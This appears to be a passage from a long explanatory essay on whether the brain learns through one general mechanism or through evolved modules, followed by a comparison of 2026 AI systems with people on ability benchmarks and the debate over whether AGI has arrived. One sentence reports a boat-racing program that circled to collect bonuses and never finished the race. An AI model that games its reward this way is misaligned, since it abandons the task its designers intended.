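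Vernon Mountcastle turned this impression into a theory. In the 1950s he lowered a fine electrode into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Haueis recounts in *The life of the cortical column* (2016) that when the electrode went straight down, most of the cells it passed responded to the same spot on the body and the same kind of stimulation, such as pressure on the skin or rotation of a joint. When it went in at 45 degrees, the spot shifted gradually. Mountcastle inferred that the cells form vertical columns up to half a millimetre wide. In 1978 he proposed that columns throughout the cortex perform the same operation on whatever input they get. He wrote that there was "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex". He cited a count by Rockel and colleagues, who had found about 110 neurons in a narrow cylinder of cortex almost wherever they looked.

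Later work has cast doubt on the column as a universal unit. Haueis writes that some species without columns have the abilities columns were supposed to explain, and that most neuroscientists today would dispute that the cortex consists of uniform columns. The claim that cell counts are uniform is also in doubt. In 2008 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of cortex varies about threefold across nine primate species. These findings weaken the case for a general learner, because the uniform look of the cortex was a main reason to suspect a uniform learning method. They don't rule one out, since the same method could run without columns and in tissue of varying density.

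### Sending sight to the hearing region

An experiment can test the idea more directly by giving a brain region input it doesn't normally receive. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes surgery that does this in newborn hamsters and ferrets, whose neural connections are still growing. Surgeons destroy one of the optic nerve's usual targets and cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. Fibres from the eye then grow into the vacant part of the thalamus, which passes their signals to the auditory cortex.

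In the normal visual cortex, many cells respond best to an edge at a particular tilt, and cells that prefer the same tilt sit together. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports such groups in the auditory cortex of rewired ferrets, though their arrangement was less orderly than in the normal visual cortex.

In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000), von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether ferrets could use visual signals rerouted to the auditory pathway. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes the test. The researchers rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferret to go left when its normal side received a light and right when it heard a sound, then showed a light to the rewired side. A ferret that treated the signal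 as a sound should have gone right, but the ferrets went left, as they had been trained to do for light.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept that the ferrets' behaviour depended on the rewired region, because the behaviour disappeared when researchers destroyed that region. But the ferrets only had to detect a light, not judge the tilt of an edge, which was the new function the region had supposedly acquired. An auditory region already detects signals, so Makin and Krakauer think it applied an old computation to a new input.

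Two other findings limit what the rewiring can prove. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) found in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* that rewiring changed the connections between the two halves of the cortex but not those from the thalamus to the cortex, so input did not reshape everything. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* reports cells in that region that respond to light, so the auditory cortex may not start out as purely a hearing region.

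The effect also works in the other direction. Izraeli et al. (2002) removed the eyes of newborn hamsters and found that sound then activated parts of the brain that normally serve sight. In people who are blind from an early age, the visual cortex responds to touch when they read Braille. When Cohen et al. (1997) briefly disrupted it with magnetic pulses, these readers made more errors. The same pulses did not impair sighted people identifying raised letters by touch, so the blind readers were using their visual cortex to read. A later study found no such effect in people who had lost their sight after about the age of 14.

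These results show that a sensory region can use input from another sense, if the change comes early. They are weaker evidence that any region can learn anything, because sight, hearing and touch all involve finding patterns in signals from a sense organ. Bioprocess Online (2000) quotes Sur as saying that other areas could take over from a lost visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice".

### A scaled-up primate brain

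Herculano-Houzel's counts support the general learner in another way. She estimates that the human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, with 16 billion in the cortex and 69 billion in the cerebellum. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as heavy, because the cells are also larger. A primate brain with ten times as many is only about 11 times as heavy. A brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh around 35 kilograms if it followed the rodent rule, but roughly as much as a human brain does if it followed the primate rule. The human brain therefore has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size.

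Such growth may need little new design. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026), a review article that has not been peer-reviewed, puts the human cortex at twice the size of a chimpanzee's and attributes the difference to more division among the cells that produce neurons. If each of these cells divides once more before it starts making neurons, their number doubles.

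A neuron count doesn't show that the wiring stayed the same, however, and more neurons do not reliably produce human-like abilities. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, nearly all of them in the cerebellum. By one estimate, the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice the human figure. Either having more neurons is not enough to produce human-like abilities, or whales have abilities that nobody has measured.

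### The universal learner and its critics

In his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, Jacob Cannell draws on much of this evidence to argue that people learn all their significant mental procedures. In his view, evolution supplied the learning machinery, a reward system, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. He says 99.999 per cent of the adult mind is learned, but does not show how he arrived at that number.

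Even a general learner may need a way to connect its parts, but in Cannell's account that mechanism is itself learned. He assigns the job to the basal ganglia, which he compares to a computer's central processor. In his simplified model, N modules have N² possible links, and the basal ganglia learn to open and close each one. With 100 modules there are 10,000 links. If signals about all of them fed into the control of each, the controller would need 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million connections, which is about the limit of what he considers feasible. He notes that an LSTM uses gates of the same general kind.

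Readers of the essay raised good objections. One pointed out that rewired regions work less well than the originals, and that a newborn horse can walk and run within hours, too soon to have learned how. The same reader noted that brain areas sit in nearly the same places in everyone. If the brain learned everything, its layout should vary between people, as artificial networks vary from one training run to the next.

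Cannell attributed the poor performance of the rewired regions partly to crude surgery, and the horse's walking to innate circuits in the brainstem. He argued that the layout is constant because, in every brain, the region that receives fibres from the eyes becomes the visual region. This is a reasonable explanation for the first stages of sight and hearing. It is also a partial concession, because the inherited wiring that delivers the right input to the right place is then part of the design.

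Another commenter asked whether anyone had seen cortex take on a drastically different purpose, such as motor cortex receiving input from the senses. Cannell couldn't recall a specific example, and he agreed that the brain is not a pure universal learner.

Research on faces gives some support to both views. Certain patches of cortex respond mainly to faces, and their location is similar across people. In 2017 Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing any faces did not develop these patches, which suggests that the patches need experience to form. But in 2020 Ratan Murty and colleagues found a face-selective response in the usual place in people born blind, as they felt models of faces with their hands. This suggests that inherited connections strongly influence where the patches form.

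### Evolved modules

The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby hold the opposite view. In a passage quoted by Cannell, they describe the mind as "a crowded zoo of evolved, domain-specific programs", with separate ones for recognising faces, choosing mates, finding food and watching for predators.

One argument for specialised parts is that a general learner could not get the information it needs. Suppose mating with close relatives harms the offspring. An animal can't discover this by trial and error, because the harm shows up a generation later and has many other possible causes. Evolution can still produce an aversion to such mating, because across many families, those with the aversion tend to leave more descendants.

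Their best-known experimental evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, which show A, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, and usually fewer than a quarter of people get it right. The puzzle becomes much easier if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards show beer, cola, 22 and 16. In one study, about three quarters of people correctly chose beer and 16. Cosmides found a similar improvement with unfamiliar rules from invented tribes, and concluded that people have an innate procedure for detecting cheats.

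The improvement is real, but it does not show that the procedure is innate. Adults have dealt with rules and rule-breakers all their lives and could have learned a general way of checking them. In a 1995 study by Sperber and colleagues, many participants also answered correctly when the rules had nothing to do with cheating. The argument about missing information is harder to answer, but it only requires evolution to supply the aversion or the goal, and an animal could still learn how to act on it.

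### Three ways of learning

In 1999 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed dividing the brain by how its parts learn instead of by what they learn about. He assigned learning from specific errors to the cerebellum. For example, a darts player who notices that a throw landed five centimetres too far left can see how to correct it. Doya assigned learning from rewards to the basal ganglia. A score of 20 is such a reward, since it measures how good the throw was but doesn't show how to improve it. He assigned the discovery of patterns to the cortex, which needs no target or score, as when the player gets used to the look of the board.

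Doya's division of the brain by kind of learning is less clean than it first appeared. In 2017 Wagner and colleagues reported cells in the mouse cerebellum that respond to an expected reward. Still, on his account a builder would need only a few learning methods, all of which engineers already have. Different kinds of learning also do not necessarily need different networks, since engineers train the same weights in a language model first to predict text and then with rewards.

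### Variety below the cortex

The most important evidence since 2023 comes from atlases of cell types, which group large numbers of cells by the genes active in them. In late 2023, Yao and colleagues sorted the cells of the mouse brain into 5,322 groups.

Most of the variety in cell types lies deep in the brain, above all in the hypothalamus and brainstem, according to Chen and Macosko, whose laboratories produced one of the atlases. The cortex, the striatum (the main input to the basal ganglia) and the cerebellum mostly repeat the same few types with modest local changes. Neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have the greatest variety, and one 2004 estimate put the number of cell types there at up to 1,000. An atlas of the adult human brain by Siletti and colleagues, also from 2023, also shows great variety in the midbrain and hindbrain.

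Chen and Macosko describe the difference with a power law:

types = c × neurons^k

They report a small k for the regions that learn and a large k for the others. If k is 0.2, a region with 1,000 times as many neurons has only about four times as many cell types, but if k is 1, it has 1,000 times as many. They think the learning regions grow by copying a standard unit, while the deep regions add a new type of cell for each new job.

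One such job is swallowing, for which a circuit in the brainstem has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order and adjust to breathing so that food does not enter the airway. An animal that had to learn this by trial and error might choke before it succeeded. Chen and Macosko compare circuits of this kind to the part of a company's software that handles tax rules and other special cases, each of which somebody has to code separately.

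The atlases fit the idea of a general learner in the cortex with many innate circuits below it, but they do not prove either part. Cells of one type can have different connections, and a count of types does not measure how much design went into the wiring. The power law compares regions within the mouse brain, so the claim about how those regions evolved is an inference. Chen and Macosko thank Steven Byrnes for inspiring their division into two systems, so their interpretation is not independent support for his theory.

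### A learner with innate teachers

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, proposes that more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and hippocampus, starts with no useful content and learns it all. He distinguishes such learning from plasticity, which also covers an innate circuit with a single adjustable setting. The rest of the brain, which he calls the steering subsystem, is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. By Herculano-Houzel's figures, the cortex and cerebellum have about 99 per cent of the brain's neurons, so the innate part would be tiny by neuron count.

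Marblestone, Wayne and Kording suggested an earlier version of this idea in 2016. In their version, the brain learns by reducing errors, as artificial networks do, but the error differs between regions and changes as the animal grows. They also expected the brain to have specialised structures for tasks such as storing memories and routing information. Marblestone returned to the subject in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which explains how innate signals could teach a general learner.

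A 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman learns to recognise hands and the direction of gaze without having either concept built in, which shows how little innate knowledge might be enough. It starts with a simple detector for events in which one thing makes another move. The cause is usually a hand, so these events provide labelled examples of hands. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so the system can then use hand positions, together with a face detector, to learn where a person is looking.

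It is harder to explain how a fixed circuit could respond to an idea that the animal learns later. People can feel shame in front of a colleague they admire, but evolution can't have built a detector for colleagues. Byrnes proposes a set of learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors. Each one receives signals from many cells whose responses are learned, and learns to predict what one innate circuit is about to do.

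Suppose an innate circuit makes a child flinch when a dog lunges. One learned cell is active when a dog growls and another when the child is in the garden. The assessor's prediction is the sum of the weights of the active cells, and after each event it changes those weights by half its error. Both weights start at 0.

Growl in the garden, flinch: prediction 0, error 1, so both weights rise to 0.5

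Quiet garden, no flinch: prediction 0.5, error −0.5, so the garden weight falls to 0.25

After another round of both events, the growl weight is about 0.63 and the garden weight about 0.19. They continue towards 1 and 0, and from then on a growl alone can trigger the alarm.

This bears on the joining premise, because the innate circuit never has to decode the learner's internal numbers, whereas one separately trained network would have to decode another's. The assessor learns which of the learner's numbers matter, and it can do so in every brain even if the learned cells differ from one brain to another.

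Some evidence from animals fits the theory. According to Asterisk, fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send separate teaching signals to different compartments of a learning centre. A young songbird practises by comparing its own song with a memory of its tutor's, and dopamine neurons signal whether a note came out better or worse than expected. These signals are suppressed when the bird sings to a potential mate, so its reward depends on both a learned memory and the situation. But Byrnes predicts hundreds or thousands of assessors in mammals. Marblestone acknowledges that the details of the theory are far from confirmed and that testing them would take large brain-mapping projects.

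### What a builder would have to add

| View | What a scaled network still needs | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| One general learner | Suitable data, a simple reward and perhaps a learned router | Abilities of the cortex that appear without relevant experience |
| Many evolved modules | A separate design for most abilities, and links between them | One network that learns most abilities by the same method |
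| A few kinds of learning | Several learning methods and a way to divide work between them | Regions that all learn equally well from errors, rewards and patterns |
| A learner with innate signals | Many teaching signals, and predictors that tie them to learned ideas | Normal social learning in animals that lack the innate circuits |

Language models are the strongest evidence that a system does not need a separate design for each ability. One architecture, trained mainly to predict text, has learned to translate, write programs and answer questions about law. Evolved modules are therefore at most one way to match human performance. The success of language models is much weaker evidence about how the brain performs these tasks.

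These models may also have avoided the need for innate teachers by learning from people who had them. A novel reflects its author's fear, shame and curiosity, so a network can learn what embarrasses people without having a circuit for embarrassment. Chen and Macosko still see a gap here. Developers add human preferences mostly after the main training, through a reward model fitted to people's judgements, whereas an animal has its drives from the start. A poorly designed reward can also lead a good learner to pursue the wrong goal. In one boat-racing game, a program stopped trying to finish the race because it scored more by circling to collect bonuses.

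Byrnes goes further. He doubts that today's language models will scale to general intelligence, and he expects developers to converge on a system that learns continually, as the brain does, under the control of built-in signals. Simple rewards have so far worked well where a computer can check the answer, which suggests he is most likely to be right about skills such as comforting a friend or deciding what is worth exploring. Nobody can write an equally simple check for these skills, and people can describe them in text more easily than they can teach them that way. If larger models trained with a few simple rewards acquire such skills anyway, that will suggest the brain's innate signals evolved to solve a problem that engineers don't have. If progress depends on adding one hand-made signal after another, most of the remaining work will be in designing the signals, even if a single network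 does all the learning.

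## How systems of 2026 compare with people across abilities

Current systems far exceed most people at some cognitive tasks and fail at others that a child can do. How close they are to people overall therefore depends on which abilities one lists and how one combines them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to do both. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency, and it scores systems against this definition from 0 to 100 per cent.

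### Ten abilities with ten points each

The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to over a century of test results. Factor analysis is a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The list includes speed, which is not among Google DeepMind's ten faculties. Each ability is worth ten points.

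| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Calculate a probability with dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
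| Storing long-term memories | Recall a film seen last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Recognise a shape after a rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of a picture as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A third of the 30-point gain comes from vision and hearing, which the tested version of GPT-4 lacked. Mathematics and reasoning account for another 13 points. Both models scored zero out of four on avoiding made-up facts, and neither could store a new memory that lasted beyond the conversation.

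Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers. But people grade the results by hand, and two careful graders could reach different totals. Anyone may grade a newer model, but in August 2026 their project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. No model of 2026 has an official score, so the 57 per cent score describes the state of the art in 2025.

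They also warn that developers can use a strong ability to compensate for a weak one. For example, a model that can take in a very long text can reread a whole project at every step instead of remembering it. This works for tasks that last an afternoon, but it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of experience. They suggest that better memory might come from an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, which would be a modification of existing networks.

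### Problems with a single total

A simple average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a mind can't work this way if its abilities depend on one another. He replaces the average with a family of means:

M_p = ((s_1^p + s_2^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s_1 to s_n are the scores, and p sets how much low scores pull down the result. For scores of 90 and 10, p = 1 gives the ordinary average of 50. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, 30, and p = −1 gives 18. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24 per cent.

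GPT-5 scores zero for storing memories, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero. Fourati therefore replaces the zero with a tiny number, but the result depends heavily on the number chosen. If the score were 1 per cent, the geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores would be about 39. If it were 0.0001 per cent, the mean would be about 15, although no test could distinguish between those two scores. Raising the same score to 30 per cent would bring the geometric mean to 54, while the ordinary average would rise only from 57 to 60. The stricter measure is therefore useful for exposing the missing ability, but its exact value means little for a system with a score at or near zero.

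Fourati also points out that 24 per cent is close to GPT-5 Pro's score of about 18 per cent on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. This is weak support, because OpenAI now reports 95 per cent on that test for GPT-6 Astra, and by the same reasoning Astra would be almost a complete AGI.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He argues that slowness and an inability to retain anything should not lower a system's score equally, because a slow system can still learn and reason, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on experience. He suggests illustrative weights based partly on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, including 14 per cent for reasoning and 6 per cent for speed.

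Applied to the scores above, these weights raise GPT-5's total from 57 to about 64 per cent. They give the storage of memories only 7 per cent, less than equal weighting does, so they worsen the problem Reynolds complained about. He calls the weights a starting point and wants testers to publish both totals. His weights show how hard it is for a weighted sum to represent an ability that all the others depend on.

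Reynolds also objects that a model might score 70 per cent on a kind of problem today and 30 per cent tomorrow, once the conversation containing the useful context is gone. This is harder to fix by recalculating than his other objection. He proposes teaching a system something, closing the session, waiting, and then testing it without access to the earlier text. Hendrycks and colleagues had already accepted much of this criticism. They write that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile, not just the total.

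### The newest results

The table below is a rough profile of this kind. The first four scores were reported by OpenAI, which has an interest in the results, in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of the model. The other three are older and come from different systems.

| Ability | Test | System | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath Tier 4, September 2026 | 97.6% | No score on the same problems |
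| Long software tasks | Terminal-Bench 4.0, September 2026 | 57.9% | None given |
| Computer use | OSWorld 2.0, September 2026 | 72.6% | None given |
| Finding a control on a screen | ScreenSpot-Pro, September 2026 | 92.7% | None given |
| Simple visual puzzles | BabyVision, January 2026 | 49.7% | 94.1% |
| Passing as human in a chat | Turing test, March 2025 | 73% | 27% |
| Household tasks with a simulated robot | BEHAVIOR Challenge, 2025 | 26% | People operated the robot to provide examples |

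The first four rows have no human scores, which is a serious gap. Test designers choose problems that current models do badly on, so a score of 57.9 per cent could be far above or far below what a good professional would get. These results show progress from one model to the next, but they can't establish that any model performs as well as people.

**Mathematics** has the strongest evidence. Tier 4 of FrontierMath consists of research-level problems written by mathematicians. In a 2025 competition on problems from the easier main set, eight teams of mathematicians and students solved about 19 per cent on average, with four and a half hours and internet access. Few people could come close to 97.6 per cent on Tier 4.

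Astra has also contributed to new mathematics. Some prime numbers lie close together, such as 101 and 103. For more than a decade, the best proven result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped to lower it to 186. This compares Astra with the best people in the field rather than with a typical adult, though on a problem where a proof is clearly right or wrong.

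Results on **long software tasks** are less even. On Terminal-Bench, a model must complete jobs by typing commands into a computer. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 37.3 per cent on the same version of the test, so the improvement was large. On OpenAI's internal tests, Astra completed 63.9 per cent of database migrations but only 40.9 per cent of data science tasks. These tasks are much closer to ordinary office work than work on prime numbers is, and Astra's scores on them are much lower, although the tests may differ in difficulty.

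On **computer use**, Astra's score cannot be compared directly with people's because the two come from different versions of the OSWorld test. People completed about 72 per cent of the tasks in the original 2024 version. Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which contains different tasks, and its score includes partial credit for unfinished ones. In a simulation of its speed, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

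How well a system does at **perception** depends on what it has to see. Astra is very good at locating a small button in a crowded professional program. It scored 0.84 out of 1 on a test of reading printed string quartets, on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.19. The BabyVision test uses puzzles that need almost no language, such as following a line through a tangle. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored about half as high as adults and lower than six-year-olds. Later models may well do better, since the other visual scores rose quickly.

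The choice of test matters most for **social reasoning**. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people. The model did at least as well as people at recognising false beliefs and hints, but worse at noticing tactless remarks. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for inferring what others believe, and gave GPT-5 full marks. In one of their examples, a shopper picks up a sealed can of mouldy crisps, and the model must judge whether the shopper knows about the mould. Such puzzles test whether a model can work out what somebody believes when the relevant facts fit into a paragraph, but they provide little evidence about whether it would notice over several months that a colleague had become unhappy.

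The 73 per cent in the table is how often judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person when asked which was human, after chatting with both for five minutes. The model had instructions to play a particular kind of young person, and without them judges chose it only 36 per cent of the time. The result shows that a language model can imitate casual conversation very well, and that judges can be easy to fool. In the same study, they chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, over a real person 23 per cent of the time.

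**Learning on the job** is still the clearest gap. OpenAI has added an experimental feature to Codex, its programming tool, that lets Astra keep notes during a long project and search its earlier work. Astra also scored 96.3 per cent on a test of finding one of eight similar items in a text of half a million to a million tokens. With such software, a system could probably recall yesterday's grocery list and earn some of the points that GPT-5 missed. Neither the feature nor the test score shows whether it would become a better accountant after six months in one office. A fair test would give the same new job to a model and several newly hired people, and compare how their error rates fell from week to week.

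**Physical manipulation** lags furthest behind. The BEHAVIOR Challenge of 2025 had 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, and the winning system scored 26 per cent even with partial credit. People had recorded examples of the tasks by remotely controlling the same simulated robot, so its body did not make them impossible. The winning system built on a network from the company Physical Intelligence. An earlier version of that network joins a vision-language model of about three billion weights to a network of about 300 million that produces movements. The method therefore follows the 2017 claim closely, but its results so far are poor by human standards. Much of the gap may be because it has had far less data to learn from than language models have.

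Whether robots' physical skills count in this comparison depends on which abilities are listed. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the body. *Elephants Don't Write Sonnets* (2026), from a Brown University group that works on robots, argues that language models are fluent but still lack something profound. Its title recalls "Elephants Don't Play Chess", a 1990 essay in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks held that intelligence should be built up from acting in the physical world. Catching a falling cup requires quick prediction, so it seems arbitrary to treat it as purely physical.

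### Secret designs

OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but its announcement doesn't describe the architecture. Other leading laboratories also keep most details of their best models secret. This limits what anyone can infer about the 2017 claim. Astra's scores are strong evidence that existing architectures can do a great deal if it contains only transformers, experts and recurrent layers of known kinds, but weaker evidence if it also relies on an unpublished principle.

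Open models give some indirect evidence of how far known parts can go. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. It is a mixture-of-experts transformer that uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token. Half its attention layers cover only nearby text, and the others cover all of it. OpenAI reported that it came close on the main reasoning tests to o4-mini, a model the company had released four months earlier and whose design is secret. Known parts were therefore enough to reach roughly that level. The open models Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear and Olmo Hybrid also consist of parts with published descriptions, mostly in the combinations of recurrent and attention layers discussed earlier.

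Researchers can repeat the same comparison for newer models. When a model with a published design matches a secret one on a fair test, it shows that reaching that level didn't require a secret architecture. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the highest scores required one. Many developers of open models publish the weights but not the training data, so outsiders can inspect the network but can't see everything that made it perform well.

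### The debate in Nature

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the philosopher David Danks argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that AI had already reached this level. They started from a common definition of general intelligence, which requires a system to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".

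They think people demand too much of machines. According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, they argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual has either. It also doesn't need to resemble or surpass the human mind. They sort the evidence into three levels. At the lowest, a system can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it can win olympiad medals and solve doctoral-level problems in several fields, and at the highest, it makes revolutionary discoveries. They argue that the best language models have reached the expert level, and that we credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

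Their answers to objections vary in strength. They answer the criticism that language models make things up by saying that people have false memories too. They also respond to the criticism that models need far more examples than children do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who needed a single year. This is right about the chess masters, who have already reached that level. It is less convincing for general intelligence, because a new employee has to learn an unfamiliar job within weeks, and one who learns slowly will perform poorly.

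Chen and colleagues also deny that intelligence requires a body, and mention Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, finds this inconsistent. If the definition refers to nearly all the cognitive tasks that people do, and some of those involve controlling a body, a system without one can't meet it. Chen and colleagues can avoid the objection by excluding motor control from cognition, but then their conclusion depends heavily on which tasks they count as cognitive.

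Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, objects to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. He argues that a large enough look-up table could in principle give a suitable answer to every possible message, yet nobody would call it intelligent. For messages of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 30, such a table would need about 10^1,477 entries, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build it but says his point is conceptual. I think he is right that behaviour doesn't logically prove intelligence, but the size of the table matters in practice. A real network is much too small to store every answer, so it must have learned some regularities that let it answer new questions.

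*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), one of the replies Nature published, argues that language models are less mysterious than people because engineers know they work by optimised token prediction. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. But the training goal explains why the weights changed, not how the resulting network solves a particular equation. And if a complete explanation ruled out intelligence, a neuroscience that fully explained the brain would rule it out in people. Vannacci could answer that the concept of intelligence comes from humans, so people qualify whatever neuroscience discovers. The argument would then be more about the meaning of "intelligence" than about what machines can do.

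In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, and that companies can train for them. General intelligence has traditionally meant flexible competence in new situations. They think current systems lack this because these systems have no lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and check their work.

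In one study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was sparse or contradictory, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models still gave confident answers. This difference counts against the claim that models behave like people. It also matters for performance, because a doctor or an editor has to know when not to decide.

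Some of their other evidence is out of date. They cite 2023 studies of workplace automation, done before models learned to reason at length, and they describe AI's mathematical results as rapid recombination of existing techniques. That description may also fit Astra's work on primes, but it fits much human mathematics too. Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder to explain as the product of training for a known test, though those games are small closed worlds.

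Much of this debate arises because people mean different things by "general intelligence". Chen and colleagues mostly argue that the systems match human performance. Maudlin and Vannacci mostly ask about mechanisms, and the study of news sources concerns behaviour. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim that AGI has arrived to functionalism, a theory that identifies mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of. A reader who rejects functionalism can accept every score in the tables and still deny that the systems think.

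Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested this dependence on definitions by applying several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on performance. It did not hold under definitions based on a psychological profile or on learning efficiency, and the result was unclear under a definition based on replacing human labour. He did all the scoring himself. His evidence came from 2024 and 2025, so newer results could change some of the verdicts. For example, one of his sources reported that the best entry in a 2025 ARC competition scored 24 per cent.

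### Those who think something is missing

Yann LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks and led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a system has to learn how the world behaves from video and action. He also argues that a model that writes one token at a time will drift away from a correct answer, because the small chance of error at each token adds up.

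However, models trained to reason can check and correct their work, and their results in mathematics are hard to reconcile with the strong form of this argument. His point about the physical world fits the evidence better, given the robot scores.

LeCun's alternative, proposed in 2022, is a system with separate modules for perception, memory, action, predicting the world and judging how good a situation is. Most of the modules would be neural networks trained by gradient descent, though the proposal is often mistaken for a rejection of neural networks. He wants the prediction module to predict abstract descriptions of what will happen, because most details of a future image are unpredictable and irrelevant. If he is right, language models alone will fall short, but modifying and combining known kinds of network might still reproduce most human cognitive tasks.

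Others expect a few more ideas to be enough. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in late 2025 that developers should push scaling as far as possible but would probably also need one or two more breakthroughs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own laboratory, said in November 2025 that the years of simple scaling were giving way to a new period of research, because models generalise much worse than people. The modification premise could still hold under either prediction, because a breakthrough might be a new arrangement of known operations.

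In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The 475 respondents were mostly academics, and they answered before GPT-5 existed. The question didn't cover modifying or combining existing architectures, so someone could agree with the majority and still believe the 2017 claim.

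Forecasts of dates are even harder to interpret. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Aguilera Briones notes that the median forecast gave machines a 10 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and an even chance by 2047. When researchers were asked instead about the full automation of human labour, the median date for an even chance was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, yet the answers are 69 years apart. The researchers evidently had no settled view of when machines would match people, and the wording of the question strongly affected their answers.
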